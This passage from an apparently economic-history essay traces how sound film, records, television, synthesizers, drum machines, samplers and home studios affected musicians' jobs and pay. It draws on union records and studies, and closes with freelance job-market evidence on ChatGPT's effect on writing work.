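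The clearest figures come from Scotland, where the secretary of the union's Glasgow branch kept a tally. In September 1929, 14 Scottish cinemas had sound and 70 musicians were out of work, according to Izod in *Screen Tests*, a short history from the union's archive. A year later, only 27 cinemas still lacked sound, and between 480 and 500 musicians were out of work. The timing fits sound better than a general slump as the cause, but the slump reached Scotland in the same year and the tally doesn't separate their effects. *When Squawkies Became Talkies* (Izod 2020) describes cinema owners as eager to dismiss their orchestras and argues that the dismissals added to unemployment that the Depression had already caused.

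No comparable count exists for the whole country. On June 22, 1931, 4,478 people in Great Britain were registered as wholly unemployed musicians, a figure that leaves out anyone who had already taken another job. When a member of parliament asked how many of them had lost work because of talking films, the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, had no information and doubted that she could find an earlier figure for comparison (Hansard, 1931).

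### The union's campaign and the recording ban

American musicians fought to keep their cinema jobs. In St. Louis, the union struck and picketed, and one cinema agreed to keep seven players on full pay for a few minutes of music between films, according to *Labor Troubles*. In May 1929 the San Francisco branch sued to stop cinemas from using sound equipment unless they also employed musicians, but the suit failed. The national union then appealed to audiences. TIME reported that some 600 newspapers had carried its advertisement of a robot brutally plucking a harp, part of a campaign that could cost up to $500,000. Weber said the union wasn't trying to hinder any industry. Audiences evidently liked the talkies and had no obvious reason to respond, and owners no longer needed anything the union could withhold.

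Radio stations and bars could also replace live bands with records. By 1938 the United States had at least 200,000 jukeboxes. The union had only 138,000 members in 1942, so most jukeboxes must have stood in places that had never employed a band, or at least not a union one. 99% Invisible suggests that each machine could have replaced two or three musicians, but that would mean at least 400,000 lost jobs, nearly three times the union's membership.

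Records differed from the talkies because the companies needed a constant supply of new ones, and union members played on nearly all of them. James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, thought musicians were helping to put themselves out of work. "The miners didn't make the machine that might destroy them," he said. In June 1942 he told the union's convention that its members would stop recording on August 1. More than half of the members were unemployed, according to the podcast, although many members had never made a living from music alone.

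Musicians could afford to stop recording because few of them earned their living from it. In a Gallup poll, 75% of respondents disapproved of the ban, and the director of the Office of War Information called it a threat to the war effort.

The record companies had prepared by recording day and night through late July. Bing Crosby's "White Christmas", which Decca had in stock, topped the charts for 11 weeks that year. When the stockpiles ran low, companies recorded singers, who didn't belong to the union, with choirs singing the instrumental parts. These recordings were not very successful.

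Decca settled in September 1943, and Columbia and RCA Victor settled in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record they sold, starting at a quarter of a cent on the cheapest discs. The money went into a new Recording and Transcription Fund, which the union's local branches used to hire musicians for free public concerts in places such as parks, schools and hospitals. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which prohibited employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. Petrillo called a second recording ban in 1948. It ended that December with the creation of the Music Performance Trust Fund, which served much the same purpose under an independent trustee.

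The fund paid musicians for playing live, whether or not they had made a record. This made sense if recordings were taking work from musicians in general. But a session player who performed on a hit got nothing extra from its sales, while the royalty went to musicians who hadn't played on it. Some studio musicians in Los Angeles thought the union was giving away money they had earned, and in 1958 they formed a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. In the 1960s the record companies began paying into a separate fund for session players, which divides the money according to how much each player has earned from sessions, regardless of which records sold.

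### Local television and entertainers' pay

The counts of cinema musicians show who lost jobs, but not exactly what would have happened without the technology. Television came closer to a natural experiment, and *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) used it to test Rosen's prediction that larger audiences enrich the best performers at the expense of the rest.

Early American television stations mostly broadcast live shows from studios near their own transmitters, because relayed pictures were poor. A new station therefore gave local performers a much larger audience. The government decided where stations would open first based on fixed characteristics such as population, so they did not just open wherever show business was already thriving. After the videotape recorder was invented in 1956, production moved to a few national centres, and a local station no longer gave performers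 much advantage.

Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and used census data from 1940 to 1970 on musicians, actors, dancers, athletes and other entertainers. In simplified form, the calculation is

effect of a station = change in areas that got one − change in areas that didn't

If the share of entertainers with very high pay rose by five percentage points in areas with a new station and by one point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be four points. The full calculation also accounts for permanent differences between areas and for national trends in each occupation.

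| Pay level among all US workers | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers at that level |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | About 50% more, but possibly no change |
| 90th to 95th percentile | A smaller increase |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fewer |
| Bottom quarter | More |

A television station raised the share of entertainers earning enough to be in the top 1% by an estimated four percentage points. Before television, about 4% earned that much, so a station roughly doubled their number. One beneficiary was Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and became a local star on the Los Angeles station KTLA. By the 1960s, according to Koenig, he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

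To measure television's effect on total employment, Koenig looked at every area that could receive a signal, including those with no station of their own, because people there could stay home and watch performers from the next city. The arrival of a signal reduced the number of local entertainers by about 13%, but this estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a range from about 1% to more than 20%.

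The main risk is that areas with stations were changing for other reasons. Koenig could check this because the Federal Communications Commission found an error in its model of signal interference in 1948 and stopped licensing new stations for four years, which left some places waiting for stations they had expected to get. If those places had been about to change anyway, their top entertainers should have gained and other entertainers should have lost jobs, but neither happened. Doctors, engineers and managers in areas that did get stations saw no similar jump in pay. The gain for top entertainers also disappeared after videotape arrived.

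These checks are strong evidence that television caused the changes. The study provides less evidence about musicians in particular, because it groups them with actors and athletes. The estimated gains at the top also depend heavily on the 1950 census, the only one taken between the first wave of stations and the arrival of videotape.

### Film actors and the change to sound

Sound film affected actors very differently from cinema musicians. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, followed actors' careers through the transition and found that many more careers ended, among minor actors as well as stars. Sound also made actors still working in films more likely to stop in a given period. Yet the total number of actors employed in films increased substantially.

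The two findings fit together because talkies needed actors who could speak well, and the studios brought many of them in from the stage. The actors' union, Equity, put the number of newcomers at 2,800, according to *Labor Troubles*. So an actor could lose their career even though the industry was hiring more actors than before. However, *The Birth of the Talkies* calls it a myth that most silent stars' careers collapsed, and lists several stars whose popularity grew.

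Producers of talkies used smaller casts and fewer crowd scenes, and extras as a group earned $333,000 less in 1928 than in 1927. Hanssen's total also covers only film, and some of the new film jobs may have come at the expense of jobs on stage. The number of theatre companies performing plays with a resident cast fell from 140 in 1929 to 80 in December 1930. Both the Depression and competition from talkies contributed to the decline.

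Hanssen's result shows why employment totals can mislead someone assessing how a new machine affects musicians. The number of jobs can rise even when there is a large turnover in who holds them.

### Spreading a performance and replacing it

Sound film, records and television all let one performance reach many more people. Pianists in small-town cinemas lost work because a recorded Hollywood orchestra could replace them, but each new film still needed its own recording session. Sound film therefore also created session work, though for far fewer people than had played in cinemas.

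A synthesizer or a generative music system can replace the performance itself. When a producer programs a drum part, no drummer plays it, so making more records that way creates no more work for drummers. The jobs at risk are therefore the recording jobs that survived the earlier change. The 50% loss in cinemas cannot be used to predict how many of them will disappear, because theatre owners could replace nearly all their musicians at once by buying the same film and soundtrack as everyone else. A record producer may be able to replace only some musicians, if a machine can play a convincing bass line but not a convincing saxophone solo.

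The gains may also go to different people. Local television made some entertainers rich because viewers wanted those particular people. Koenig expects superstar effects to be weak or absent where one worker can easily substitute for another. A programmed string section has no star violinist, so the savings are more likely to go to the artist, the label or the company that sells the software.

Musicians' bargaining power depends on the same distinction. Petrillo's ban hurt the record companies because their only substitutes for the players were choirs and an occasional harmonica. With sample libraries or generative systems, the companies could have kept making records, though perhaps worse ones. Unions later tried to restrict synthesizers too, but those instruments could already do part of their members' job.

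Some machines belong in both groups. A sample library spreads a real performance, but it also replaces new ones, because a composer can arrange its notes into music the players never performed.

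## Synthesizers, drum machines, samplers and home studios: the historical record

The Mellotron, a British keyboard of the 1960s, played recorded sounds from tape, as samplers later did digitally. Each key played a strip of tape holding a recorded note of a flute, a violin section or another instrument. On the large early models, the tape ran out after about seven seconds. *The Rime Of The Ancient Sampler* (Etheridge, 1993) describes the long sessions in which well-known musicians recorded the tapes. With a Mellotron, a band's keyboard player could play string parts on stage without hiring string players.

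The Musicians' Union, which represents players in Britain, tried to stop the Mellotron. In an interview quoted in Hey Dullblog's *Little Help From Our Friends?* (2026), Geoff Emerick, an engineer on the Beatles' records, remembered the union trying to prevent its manufacture. Sound On Sound mentions a long-running battle between the union and Mellotronics, the company that marketed the instrument. The union lost, and Etheridge notes that bands played Mellotrons on BBC television and that the BBC itself bought five to trigger sound effects in radio plays.

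The Mellotron probably took little work from string players. The Mark 2 weighed about 150 kg and broke down often, and most of the rock bands that toured with one would otherwise have played without strings. In the studio, a producer could use it alongside real players. The Beatles' "Strawberry Fields Forever" opens with Mellotron flutes, but George Martin also hired trumpeters and cellists for the record.

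A clearer case of replacement comes from Broadway. Les Fradkin played George Harrison in the original cast of the late-1970s show *Beatlemania*. In an online post, *Funny Anecdote from Beatlemania*, Fradkin (2002) recalled that a Mellotron served as the string section, along with a real violinist, and that union officials paid a surprise visit to inspect the Mellotron.

By then the Mellotron was already in decline, though the union had little to do with it. Reid (2008) dates the start of the decline to 1976, when cheap string machines and polyphonic synthesizers, which can play several notes at once, gave keyboard players rich orchestral sounds with much less trouble. For string players, these instruments were cheaper and more reliable competition than the Mellotron had been.

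The American union objected to the Moog, a synthesizer that the engineer Robert Moog developed in 1964. Unlike the Mellotron, it didn't need musicians to record tapes. Time's *Into Our Lives with Moog*, from the late 1960s, lists some of its first uses: the musical signature before CBS's colour programmes, a fanfare for Westinghouse commercials, and Wendy Carlos's album *Switched-On Bach*, which had sold nearly 150,000 copies. The album was a novelty that probably took no work from orchestras, but the signature and the fanfare were the sort of short, well-paid commercial work that session musicians did every day.

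According to the website Digital Music Academy, the American Federation of Musicians briefly banned the Moog, then created a new professional category called "synthesizer player". The union kept its control over sessions, because whoever operated the Moog now had to be a member working on union terms. But the change didn't help a trumpeter whose fanfare had gone to the Moog unless he learned to play one. In *At the Boundaries of Sound*, a review of Trevor Pinch and Frank Trocco's history of the Moog, Collopy says the instrument "threatened and affected" studio musicians as a group, but doesn't estimate how many were affected.

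### The 1982 motion to ban synthesizers

In January 1982 the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain with several synthesizer players instead of the orchestra he had used on his previous tour. On May 23 the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any electronic device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* quotes this wording from a book by Dylan Jones. Jones says the branch was particularly worried about West End theatres, where it imagined orchestra pits full of "technicians".

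Duxson (2022) writes in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* that the motion was never the union's official policy. In November the union's national Executive Committee passed a much more nuanced resolution on synthesizers. MusicRadar calls the November resolution a ban, and both accounts say the union lifted its ban in the late 1990s. The national union could not have lifted a ban if it had never adopted one, so the story has probably been exaggerated over time. MusicRadar could find no report of the union stopping anyone from playing a synthesizer.

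The branch still mattered. *Players' Work Time* (Williamson and Cloonan, 2016), a history of the union, describes the branch as the union's most important for many years, in a city where between a third and a half of the members lived. The branch's motion got enormous attention. The *New Musical Express* called the union "loonies", and some synthesizer players, many of them union members, briefly formed a rival body, the Union of Sound Synthesists.

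Much of what the branch wanted to protect was live work, as Manilow's tour shows. Williamson and Cloonan write that recording has only ever provided significant income for a minority of the union's members, and most of the rest depend on live work. A singer who replaces an orchestra with keyboards deprives dozens of people of a whole tour's wages. But the branch had no practical way to forbid this, because other members were playing the keyboards.

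John Street had earlier called the union's policy on technology "merely reactionary". Williamson and Cloonan disagree, arguing that the union was at least as opportunist as oppositional, because it had learned from the collapse of cinema work that simply resisting a machine seldom worked. It generally tried to control new technology or to win its members a share of the profits. By their account, the 1982 motion was out of character, which fits the national committee's decision to weaken it.

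### Drummers and drum machines

Roger Linn's LM-1, released in 1980, was one of the first drum machines to play recordings of real drums. Linn told *Sound On Sound* that most of the sounds came from his friend Art Wood, a Los Angeles session drummer. The LM-1's successor, the LinnDrum, came out in 1982 and spread quickly. Scott Fish, then managing editor of *Modern Drummer*, recalls in *Bill Bruford* (2018) that readers' main worry was that nobody would hire an expensive drummer if a machine could do what they wanted.

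The futurist Ray Hammond said on a BBC programme in 1983 that many session drummers were already out of work, according to MusicRadar's *It's cheating, if you like, for somebody who can't play an instrument*. He gave no figures. He also thought that some of the "clock-watchers" among them deserved it.

Geoff Nicholls, a working session drummer, is a better witness. Sinclair (1984) interviewed him and several other drummers and producers for *Rhythm and Fuse*, an article in the British magazine *One Two Testing*. Nicholls said drum machines had taken a lot of work from studio drummers, mostly at the bottom end of the market: demos, jingles and the nine out of ten records that were never released. Songwriters found it much easier to program a machine than to set up and record a drum kit.

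Drummers got only some of the programming work that replaced drumming. Sinclair found that producers programmed most drum machine tracks themselves. Paul Wiffen's first session as a programmer, described in Sound On Sound, was typical. The keyboard player covered the bass part with his left hand, and the producer expected Wiffen to program the drum machine, although Wiffen had never used one like it. A bassist and a drummer lost the session, and the one new job went to Wiffen, who played neither instrument.

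Other drummers did well. Richard Burgess, who drummed and produced, told Sinclair that some drummers were losing work in the short term, but that things were already settling down. He advised drummers to learn every drum machine and program better patterns than the producer could. Andy Ebsworth of the band Any Trouble had programmed percussion for a Graham Parker album. *Beat Box Ballistics* (Lewin, 1985) reports that Linn also believed non-drummers made his machines sound lifeless, though Lewin, who could program but not play, disagreed. MusicRadar's *Prince was always scared that we were going to give the Time’s* recounts how Jimmy Jam started out as a drummer and became one of the most successful producers of the decade, partly by using drum machines. His career is weak evidence about the market for session drummers, because he no longer needed one.

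The most detailed account of benefiting from drum machines is *drum machines vs real drums* (2011), a blog post by a British session player. He describes a decade in which he programmed drums almost as often as he played them, and then got a lot of work adding real drums to finished recordings. Nik Kershaw's first album, *Human Racing*, was nearly complete with a drum machine when the producer and engineer decided it felt stodgy and called him in.

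The engineer then took measurements to find out why the real drums sounded better. The drum machine kept perfect time with the programmed synthesizers, but Kershaw's guitar and the bass pushed slightly ahead of the beat going into a chorus. Without noticing, the drummer had played a few milliseconds late in the verses and a little early going into the choruses, which tied the human and programmed parts together. So producers had a musical reason to hire a drummer, at least when the budget allowed.

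That condition makes the two sides' accounts compatible. Suppose drummers used to play on 100 recordings, of which ten were released. Drum machines then replace them on 40 of the 90 unreleased recordings, but drummers are hired to program the machines on ten of those 40. Drummers now have 70 jobs, 30% fewer than before, although every released recording still has a real drummer. A drummer who worked mainly on released recordings might notice no change, while one who worked mainly on demos could lose almost half of his work.

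Interviews and memoirs also overrepresent musicians who kept working. A drummer who left the business in 1984 had less reason to write about session work in 2011, and magazines rarely asked former players for their views. This is a reason to give Nicholls's account more weight, even though cheerful stories are more common.

Sounding better than machines gave players some protection, but less than many of them hoped. The guitarist David Gilmour told Sinclair that he could no longer always tell a machine from a drummer. Iain McNabb, a musician reviewing new singles on BBC radio, complained about the computer on a record that turned out to have a human drummer. Producers could also use both machines and drummers. Sinclair cites Michael Jackson's *Thriller* as a record made with a Linn machine, but Ndugu Chancler and Jeff Porcaro also played drums on it.

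### Orchestra pits

Replacement is easier to see in theatres than in studios, because the audience, the union and the producer all know how many players a show used to have. The 1991 *Los Angeles Times* article *Strike Out the Band?* reported on several disputes. The Broadway musical *Grand Hotel* had opened with eight string players in addition to the 18 musicians required by the union contract. The producers replaced all eight with one synthesizer player, who was also a union member, cutting the orchestra from 26 to 19.

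The producers could not cut the orchestra further because the contract set a minimum of 18 musicians. Managements with no agreement in force could cut more. During a dispute with its musicians over the size of the orchestra, the Washington Opera staged Verdi's *Don Carlo* with two pianos and a synthesizer. The Long Beach Civic Light Opera staged *Hello, Dolly!* with 11 musicians, including two newly hired keyboard players.

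Some of these keyboards also created work. Small theatres told the *Los Angeles Times* that they could afford a musical with one synthesizer player but not with a band, and some dance companies had replaced taped music with a live keyboard player. These are examples of the scale effect, but small ones, since it takes seven such jobs to make up for those *Grand Hotel* cut. The jobs also go to keyboard players, so a violinist would have to change instruments to benefit.

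In 1993 musicians went on strike at the Kennedy Center in Washington, and the management announced that *The Phantom of the Opera* would go on with taped accompaniment. About 90% of ticket holders came anyway, according to David Pogue in Scientific American's *Why Digital Music Looks Set to Replace Live Performances*. Pogue takes this as a sign that audiences don't care much about live players. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because these people had already bought their tickets and made their plans, and the turnout doesn't show whether they would have paid the same price for a show advertised with taped music. But most of them did come, which is what matters most to a producer during a strike.

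In 1993, when Pogue was a Broadway musical director and a union member, the theatre owners' association asked him to demonstrate what computers and samplers could do in a show. The association was negotiating with Local 802, the New York branch of the musicians' union, and wanted to use the demonstration as leverage. Pogue withdrew after getting anonymous threats on his answering machine.

The minimums came up again ten years later. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the producers' association put the cost of each musician at $88,000 a year in salary and benefits. Bill Moriarity, president of Local 802, replied that without minimums no producer could resist cutting the band. He pointed to touring musicals, which had no minimums and used synthesizers to fill out small bands.

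Broadway producers prepared to keep their shows open during a strike with virtual orchestras, computers that play sampled instruments while an operator keeps them in time with the conductor. The musicians went on strike on March 7, 2003. Actors and stagehands refused to cross the picket lines, and almost every Broadway musical closed for four days. The settlement cut the minimum at the largest theatres from 24 to 26 players down to 18 or 19. Based on the association's own figure, six fewer players would save a show $528,000 a year.

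So the virtual orchestra may have led to pit musicians losing jobs even though it played no performances during the strike. The producers wanted to save money and would have pressed for lower minimums anyway, but the machine meant they could expect to hold out longer. The musicians depended on people on stage whom no machine could replace.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2014, when a producer in Hartford, Connecticut, planned Wagner's *Ring* cycle with a sampled orchestra. Pogue reports that the music director and two of the stars withdrew, and the producer postponed the opera. But in London that year, the National Theatre ended the contracts of five musicians in *War Horse* and used recorded music instead, according to Williamson and Cloonan.

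### Film and television scores

Television producers were replacing live players long before digital samplers went on sale. Burlingame (1997) explains how union policy encouraged this in *For the Record*, a history published by a Hollywood players' association. From 1951, the union required the producer of a filmed show to pay 5% of the show's budget into the musicians' trust fund before hiring any union players to score it. For a $50,000 episode, that was $2,500, and each rerun cost another $2,500.

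A few successful shows paid, including *I Love Lucy*. Most producers instead built libraries of music, often written in Los Angeles but recorded in England, Germany or Mexico, and reused the same cues. By 1955, four-fifths of filmed television shows had such "canned" scores. The tape recorder made this possible, but producers had good reason to use it only because American recording sessions had become so expensive.

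The British union instead stopped its members from recording library music between 1965 and 1978 (Roy, 2023, *Under suspicion*). Some of its London members opposed the embargo, understandably, since session players earned fees for making library tracks, while the risk that those tracks would later replace live players fell on musicians everywhere. Sample libraries later divided players in the same way.

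The first digital samplers were too expensive to replace many musicians. *The Yamaha DX7 in Synthesizer History* (Lavengood, 2022) reports that the Fairlight CMI came out in 1979 at a list price in the tens of thousands of dollars, and that its users were mostly successful artists such as Kate Bush. Orchestras were also expensive. Stereophile calculated that a session with 100 players cost about $21,000 under the American union's 1987 rules, which required at least $69 an hour per player and at least three hours per session. The label could use at most 45 minutes of music from that session. A Fairlight cost about as much as one or two such sessions, and a composer could use it every day.

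European players cost about a third as much per hour as American players, so labels and film companies could also save money by hiring them instead of using machines. This makes it hard to tell how much of the later decline in American session work was due to technology.

As computers became cheaper, sample libraries grew from a few notes into detailed recordings of whole orchestras. Reynolds (2023), in *Encrypted Careers*, asked graduates of the Curtis Institute, a leading American conservatory, how this had affected studio work. Nathan Farrington, a bass player who records film scores, said the Los Angeles studio business had shrunk quite a bit. He thought the libraries were probably responsible, but didn't know. The conductor Sarah Hicks said that corporate and commercial video had suffered most, because its music is more formulaic and cost matters more.

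Hicks also said that a sampled orchestra sounds nearly as good as a live one in a minimalist score of slow, repetitive lines but can't do justice to music like John Williams's. A director who prefers simpler scores can therefore reduce the demand for players even without buying a machine. The changes in taste and technology reinforce each other, since composers who work with samples have a reason to write music that samples reproduce well.

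MusicRadar argues that only the biggest films could afford a 70-piece orchestra, so sample libraries mostly serve people who would never have hired one. That's probably true of most buyers, but the argument is less convincing for television, advertising and corporate films, which used to hire ten or twenty players at a time. Technology has also brought orchestras some new work, playing film scores live at screenings, where they depend on computers to keep the players in time with the picture. Reynolds calls these concerts the biggest business orchestras now have. But the work goes largely to members of established orchestras, rather than to freelance players in Los Angeles studios.

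### How sample libraries pay the players

Musicians who record a sample library may have to compete with it for years, so a flat session fee can be a poor bargain. Andy Jones of MusicRadar attended a session in Berlin where an orchestra recorded a library for the company Orchestral Tools. He heard no complaints about technology from the players, who had just got a day's work from it.

Some players have a better deal. Far Out's *Why did the Musicians Union outlaw synthesisers in 1982?* says that members of the BBC Symphony Orchestra recorded a sample library for the British company Spitfire Audio and share in the profit from each copy sold. It doesn't give the size of the share.

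An example with invented numbers shows how much lost income such a share could replace. Suppose a library sells 10,000 copies at $500, and 80 players divide 5% of the sales. Each receives $3,125, or a little over ten session fees at $300 each. If one buyer in a thousand would otherwise have hired an 80-piece orchestra for one session, orchestral players as a group lose ten sessions, and the royalties about equal the lost fees. If one buyer in a hundred would have done so, they lose 100 sessions, and the royalties replace about a tenth of the lost fees. The players on the library may gain in both cases, because the lost sessions would mostly have gone to other players.

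### What the union figures show

Musicians' accounts can establish that machines took some jobs, but not how many. Union records are the best source for that number, since employers file a contract for each union session. Three sets of figures from New York and Los Angeles suggest very large losses.

The earliest survey figure is from 1983 to 1984, when drum machines, samplers and cheap synthesizers were arriving together. *The only thing constant is change* (Pawlo, 2024), an opinion piece in Local 802's magazine, recalls that the union's survey found 40% fewer players on New York recording contracts for that period. *A View from Behind the Glass* (Bubacz and Manchester, 2008), in the same magazine, reported on wages from film and television recording in the city. For Los Angeles, Hypebot's *LA Studio Musicians Feeling the Strain of Runaway Recordings* summarizes a report by the Los Angeles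 Alliance for a New Economy, an advocacy group with close ties to unions.

| Place and period | What fell | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1983 to 1984 | Players listed on recording contracts | 40% | Pawlo |
| New York, January 2007 to June 2008 | Musicians' wages from film and TV recording, compared with the previous 18 months | Nearly 72% | Bubacz and Manchester |
| Los Angeles, 15 years to 2013 | Wages from recording sessions, from about $50 million to $15.5 million | 68% | Hypebot |

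The 1980s figure is the most consistent with machines having caused the decline. Yamaha's DX7, a synthesizer that cost about $2,000, and the first instruments with MIDI both came out in 1983. American record sales rose in both 1983 and 1984, so a slump in the business doesn't explain the fall. Pawlo, who later represented recording musicians for the union, blames sampled sounds.

But Pawlo joined the union in 1985, after the survey, and was recalling it some 40 years later. A 40% loss in about a year would also exceed the loss in the worst year for cinema musicians, when the number in work fell by 30%, even though cinemas had a complete substitute for their orchestras. Some of the missing players may have moved to sessions without a union contract, which wouldn't appear in the count. It seems safe to conclude that union recording work in New York fell sharply in those years and that the new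 instruments were a likely cause, but the exact percentage is less certain.

The 2007–08 fall happened within 18 months, too quickly for film composers' adoption of sample libraries to explain most of it. Hollywood's writers were on strike from November 2007 to February 2008, which interrupted television production. At a meeting of nearly 200 musicians, composers and studio staff in July 2008, the chief engineer of a large Manhattan studio blamed cheaper sessions in Eastern Europe and non-union Seattle, according to Allegro's *Meeting of the Minds* (2008).

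Session wages in Los Angeles fell more gradually, by an average of between 7% and 8% a year. Here too, the report's main complaint was that film companies were recording abroad. A Los Angeles violinist loses the work whether it goes to a sample library or to an orchestra in Prague. But the distinction matters when measuring how machines affect musicians as a whole, because another violinist is paid when the work goes to Prague.

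Musicians lost jingle work for several reasons. In a mailing-list post about the decline of New York's big studios, Marcos (2006) describes one person at home with a MIDI rig making commercials for a fraction of the old cost. Marcos also blames advertising agencies that took production in-house and union rates that made large sessions unaffordable, and mentions that companies such as Volkswagen had begun using existing records in their advertisements.

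Union records could separate these causes better than the totals do. If recording abroad were the whole explanation, every section of a film orchestra should have lost work at about the same rate. If samples were responsible, players of instruments that sample well should have lost more than, say, solo saxophonists in the same city and years. Allegro's *802 Collected Almost $1 Million for Recording Musicians in 2001* mentions that Local 802 adds up its members' recording earnings every year, so the records needed for a longer and more detailed count should exist.

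### Home studios and recording engineers

Until about 1990, making a record of professional quality usually meant renting a studio with an engineer. Equipment prices then fell sharply. The ADAT, which recorded eight digital tracks on a video cassette, went on sale in the early 1990s for about $4,000, and several together could replace a professional tape machine that cost many times more. From 2004, Apple included GarageBand, a simple digital audio workstation, with its new computers. James Nova, a trombonist with the Pittsburgh Symphony, told Reynolds that high-quality recording software now costs students only a couple of hundred dollars.

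Reynolds points out that hiring a musician who records at home is also cheaper than booking a studio. The violinist Tim Fain moved to a house in Montana because it came with a home studio. Musicians who record at home keep their session fees and may get more work than before, but the engineer who used to place the microphones loses the session because the musician now does that job too.

Many famous studios closed in the 2000s, including the Hit Factory in New York in 2005, Sony's Manhattan studios in 2007 and Olympic in London in 2009. In *The Software Slump?* (2009), the geographer Andrew Leyshon traced this crisis to two changes that arrived close together. Cheap digital equipment let musicians record at home, and falling record sales, in an age of file sharing, led labels to cut their recording budgets.

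The order of events suggests that falling record revenue did much of the damage to large studios. They stayed in business alongside the ADAT for most of the 1990s, while record sales were still growing. American recorded music revenue then fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2010, and the famous studios closed during that decline. High property prices also contributed, and the Hit Factory's building became apartments. Home recording probably hurt smaller studios earlier, because they depended on demos and unsigned bands, who were the first customers to buy their own equipment.

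Leyshon's two causes also strengthened each other. A label with plenty of money might have kept booking large studios out of habit or for the sound. Once it had to cut its budget, cheap software let it spend less and still release records. We therefore can't assign each cause a separate percentage of the closures.

The number of studio closures doesn't measure how many people stopped working in recording. An engineer who loses a staff job can go freelance, rent a room and mix recordings that musicians have made at home, which are far more common than they used to be. When a studio closes, the jobs most likely to disappear are those of the assistants, who set up the tape machine and made the tea while they learned the trade. Musicians who record at home don't need assistants, so it could become harder to become an engineer even if established engineers stay busy.

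Official statistics don't reliably measure the loss of studio jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a yearly count of sound engineering technicians, but it includes people who do sound for theatres, films, podcasts and sports events, and it excludes the self-employed. If a studio closes and its engineer goes on working for the same clients from home, the count falls by one even though the engineer still makes a living, so a falling total could exaggerate the harm. A steady total could hide a large loss of studio jobs if employers such as sports arenas hired technicians in the same year.

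### Were the alarms false?

People who expect musicians to adapt to generative AI often point out that they adapted to earlier technologies. MusicRadar's article on the 1982 motion makes this case well, arguing that the union panicked about synthesizers, yet orchestras still play to full halls, and that technology has enlarged the music business by letting many more people make music. Jones concedes that machines have replaced musicians in some areas, but calls the motion "a little rash".

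The talkies alone disprove the claim that every alarm was false. Alarms about the later machines were sometimes wrong and sometimes right. The British session drummer who worked with Nik Kershaw remembered people saying that "drums were dead", and they were wrong. Nicholls complained more modestly that producers were no longer hiring drummers for demos and jingles, which had already happened. The Central London branch feared for theatre pits. Pits full of technicians didn't become the norm, but a keyboard replaced seven players at *Grand Hotel* within a decade, and a recording replaced the musicians of *War Horse*.

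Growth in the number of people making music doesn't refute these complaints either. Synthesizers and samplers gave rise to house, techno and much of hip-hop, but many of the people who made this music had never worked as session musicians. Their success didn't help a string player who lost jingle work in 1984. Finding out how the displaced players fared would require tracking them, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did with Washington's cinema musicians in 1931.

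Williamson and Cloonan distinguish between replacing musicians and de-skilling their work. The talkies replaced musicians outright. Drum machines, synthesizers and samplers, they argue, also de-skilled the work, because people could now produce music without the training that had set musicians apart. De-skilling can lower a player's fees or bargaining power while the number of people who call themselves musicians stays the same or even rises, which helps to explain why the later losses are so much harder to see. The union began to admit DJs in the 1990s.

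Optimists have solid evidence that musicians' loss of work to machines can stop and sometimes reverse. By 1991, several Hollywood studios had returned from electronic scores to traditional instruments, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Producers who tired of programmed drums hired drummers again. But in both cases, the machine had a recognizable sound that people could tire of, and somebody still had to write and program the music. Sometimes that person was a musician who had lost other work to the same machine.

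In 2011 the session drummer was still getting plenty of work replacing programmed drums with real ones, and he expected it to last "until artificial intelligence is perfected". A generative system can produce a drum part without anyone programming it, so fewer drummers would be able to keep working as he and others did in the 1980s, by moving from playing to programming and later back to playing.

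## Job-market data since generative AI arrived

Union records show that session work fell steeply in New York and Los Angeles, but they don't separate jobs lost to machines from jobs lost to orchestras abroad. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, economists studying AI have had more detailed data from freelancing websites such as Upwork. These sites match clients with people who translate documents, design logos or mix songs, and they keep a dated record of each job.

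Freelancers on these sites are paid by the task, as most session musicians are. *AI's first substitution*, a study by the business-spending company Ramp, argues that such workers will feel the effects of AI first, because clients can let contracts run out and stop posting new ones without paying severance.

No study appears to have tracked music jobs separately since song generators became convincing in 2024. The best available evidence is about writers, designers and people who sell stock images.

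### Freelance jobs after ChatGPT

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) covers almost 1.4 million job posts from a large freelancing site between July 2021 and July 2023. It groups the posts by the skills clients asked for. It classes writing, software and engineering as "automation-prone", and data entry, video services and audio services as "manual-intensive", meaning that ChatGPT could do little of the work.

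Posts of both kinds became rarer after ChatGPT came out, so a simple before-and-after comparison would blame ChatGPT for a general slump. Demirci and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method behind the estimates for local television, to remove the slump. The calculation for writing can be done by hand from their averages, which are natural logarithms of the number of posts per week in each country:

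| Type of job | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Video services | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| Audio services | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |

The log number of posts fell by an average of 0.13 for the three manual-intensive types and by 0.36 more for writing. If writing posts would otherwise have declined at the same rate as the other three, ChatGPT reduced them by about 30%, since e^−0.36 is about 0.70. The estimated reduction for all automation-prone work is 21%.

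That condition seems reasonable here. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, and Demirci and colleagues found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if it had come out a year earlier. Posts also fell most for the kinds of work that people often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT". The estimated loss is 16% instead of 21% under an alternative method that gives more weight to the most similar comparison jobs.

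Clients who kept posting automation-prone jobs raised their maximum budgets by about 6%, but each post also drew about 9% more bids, so the jobs were harder to get.

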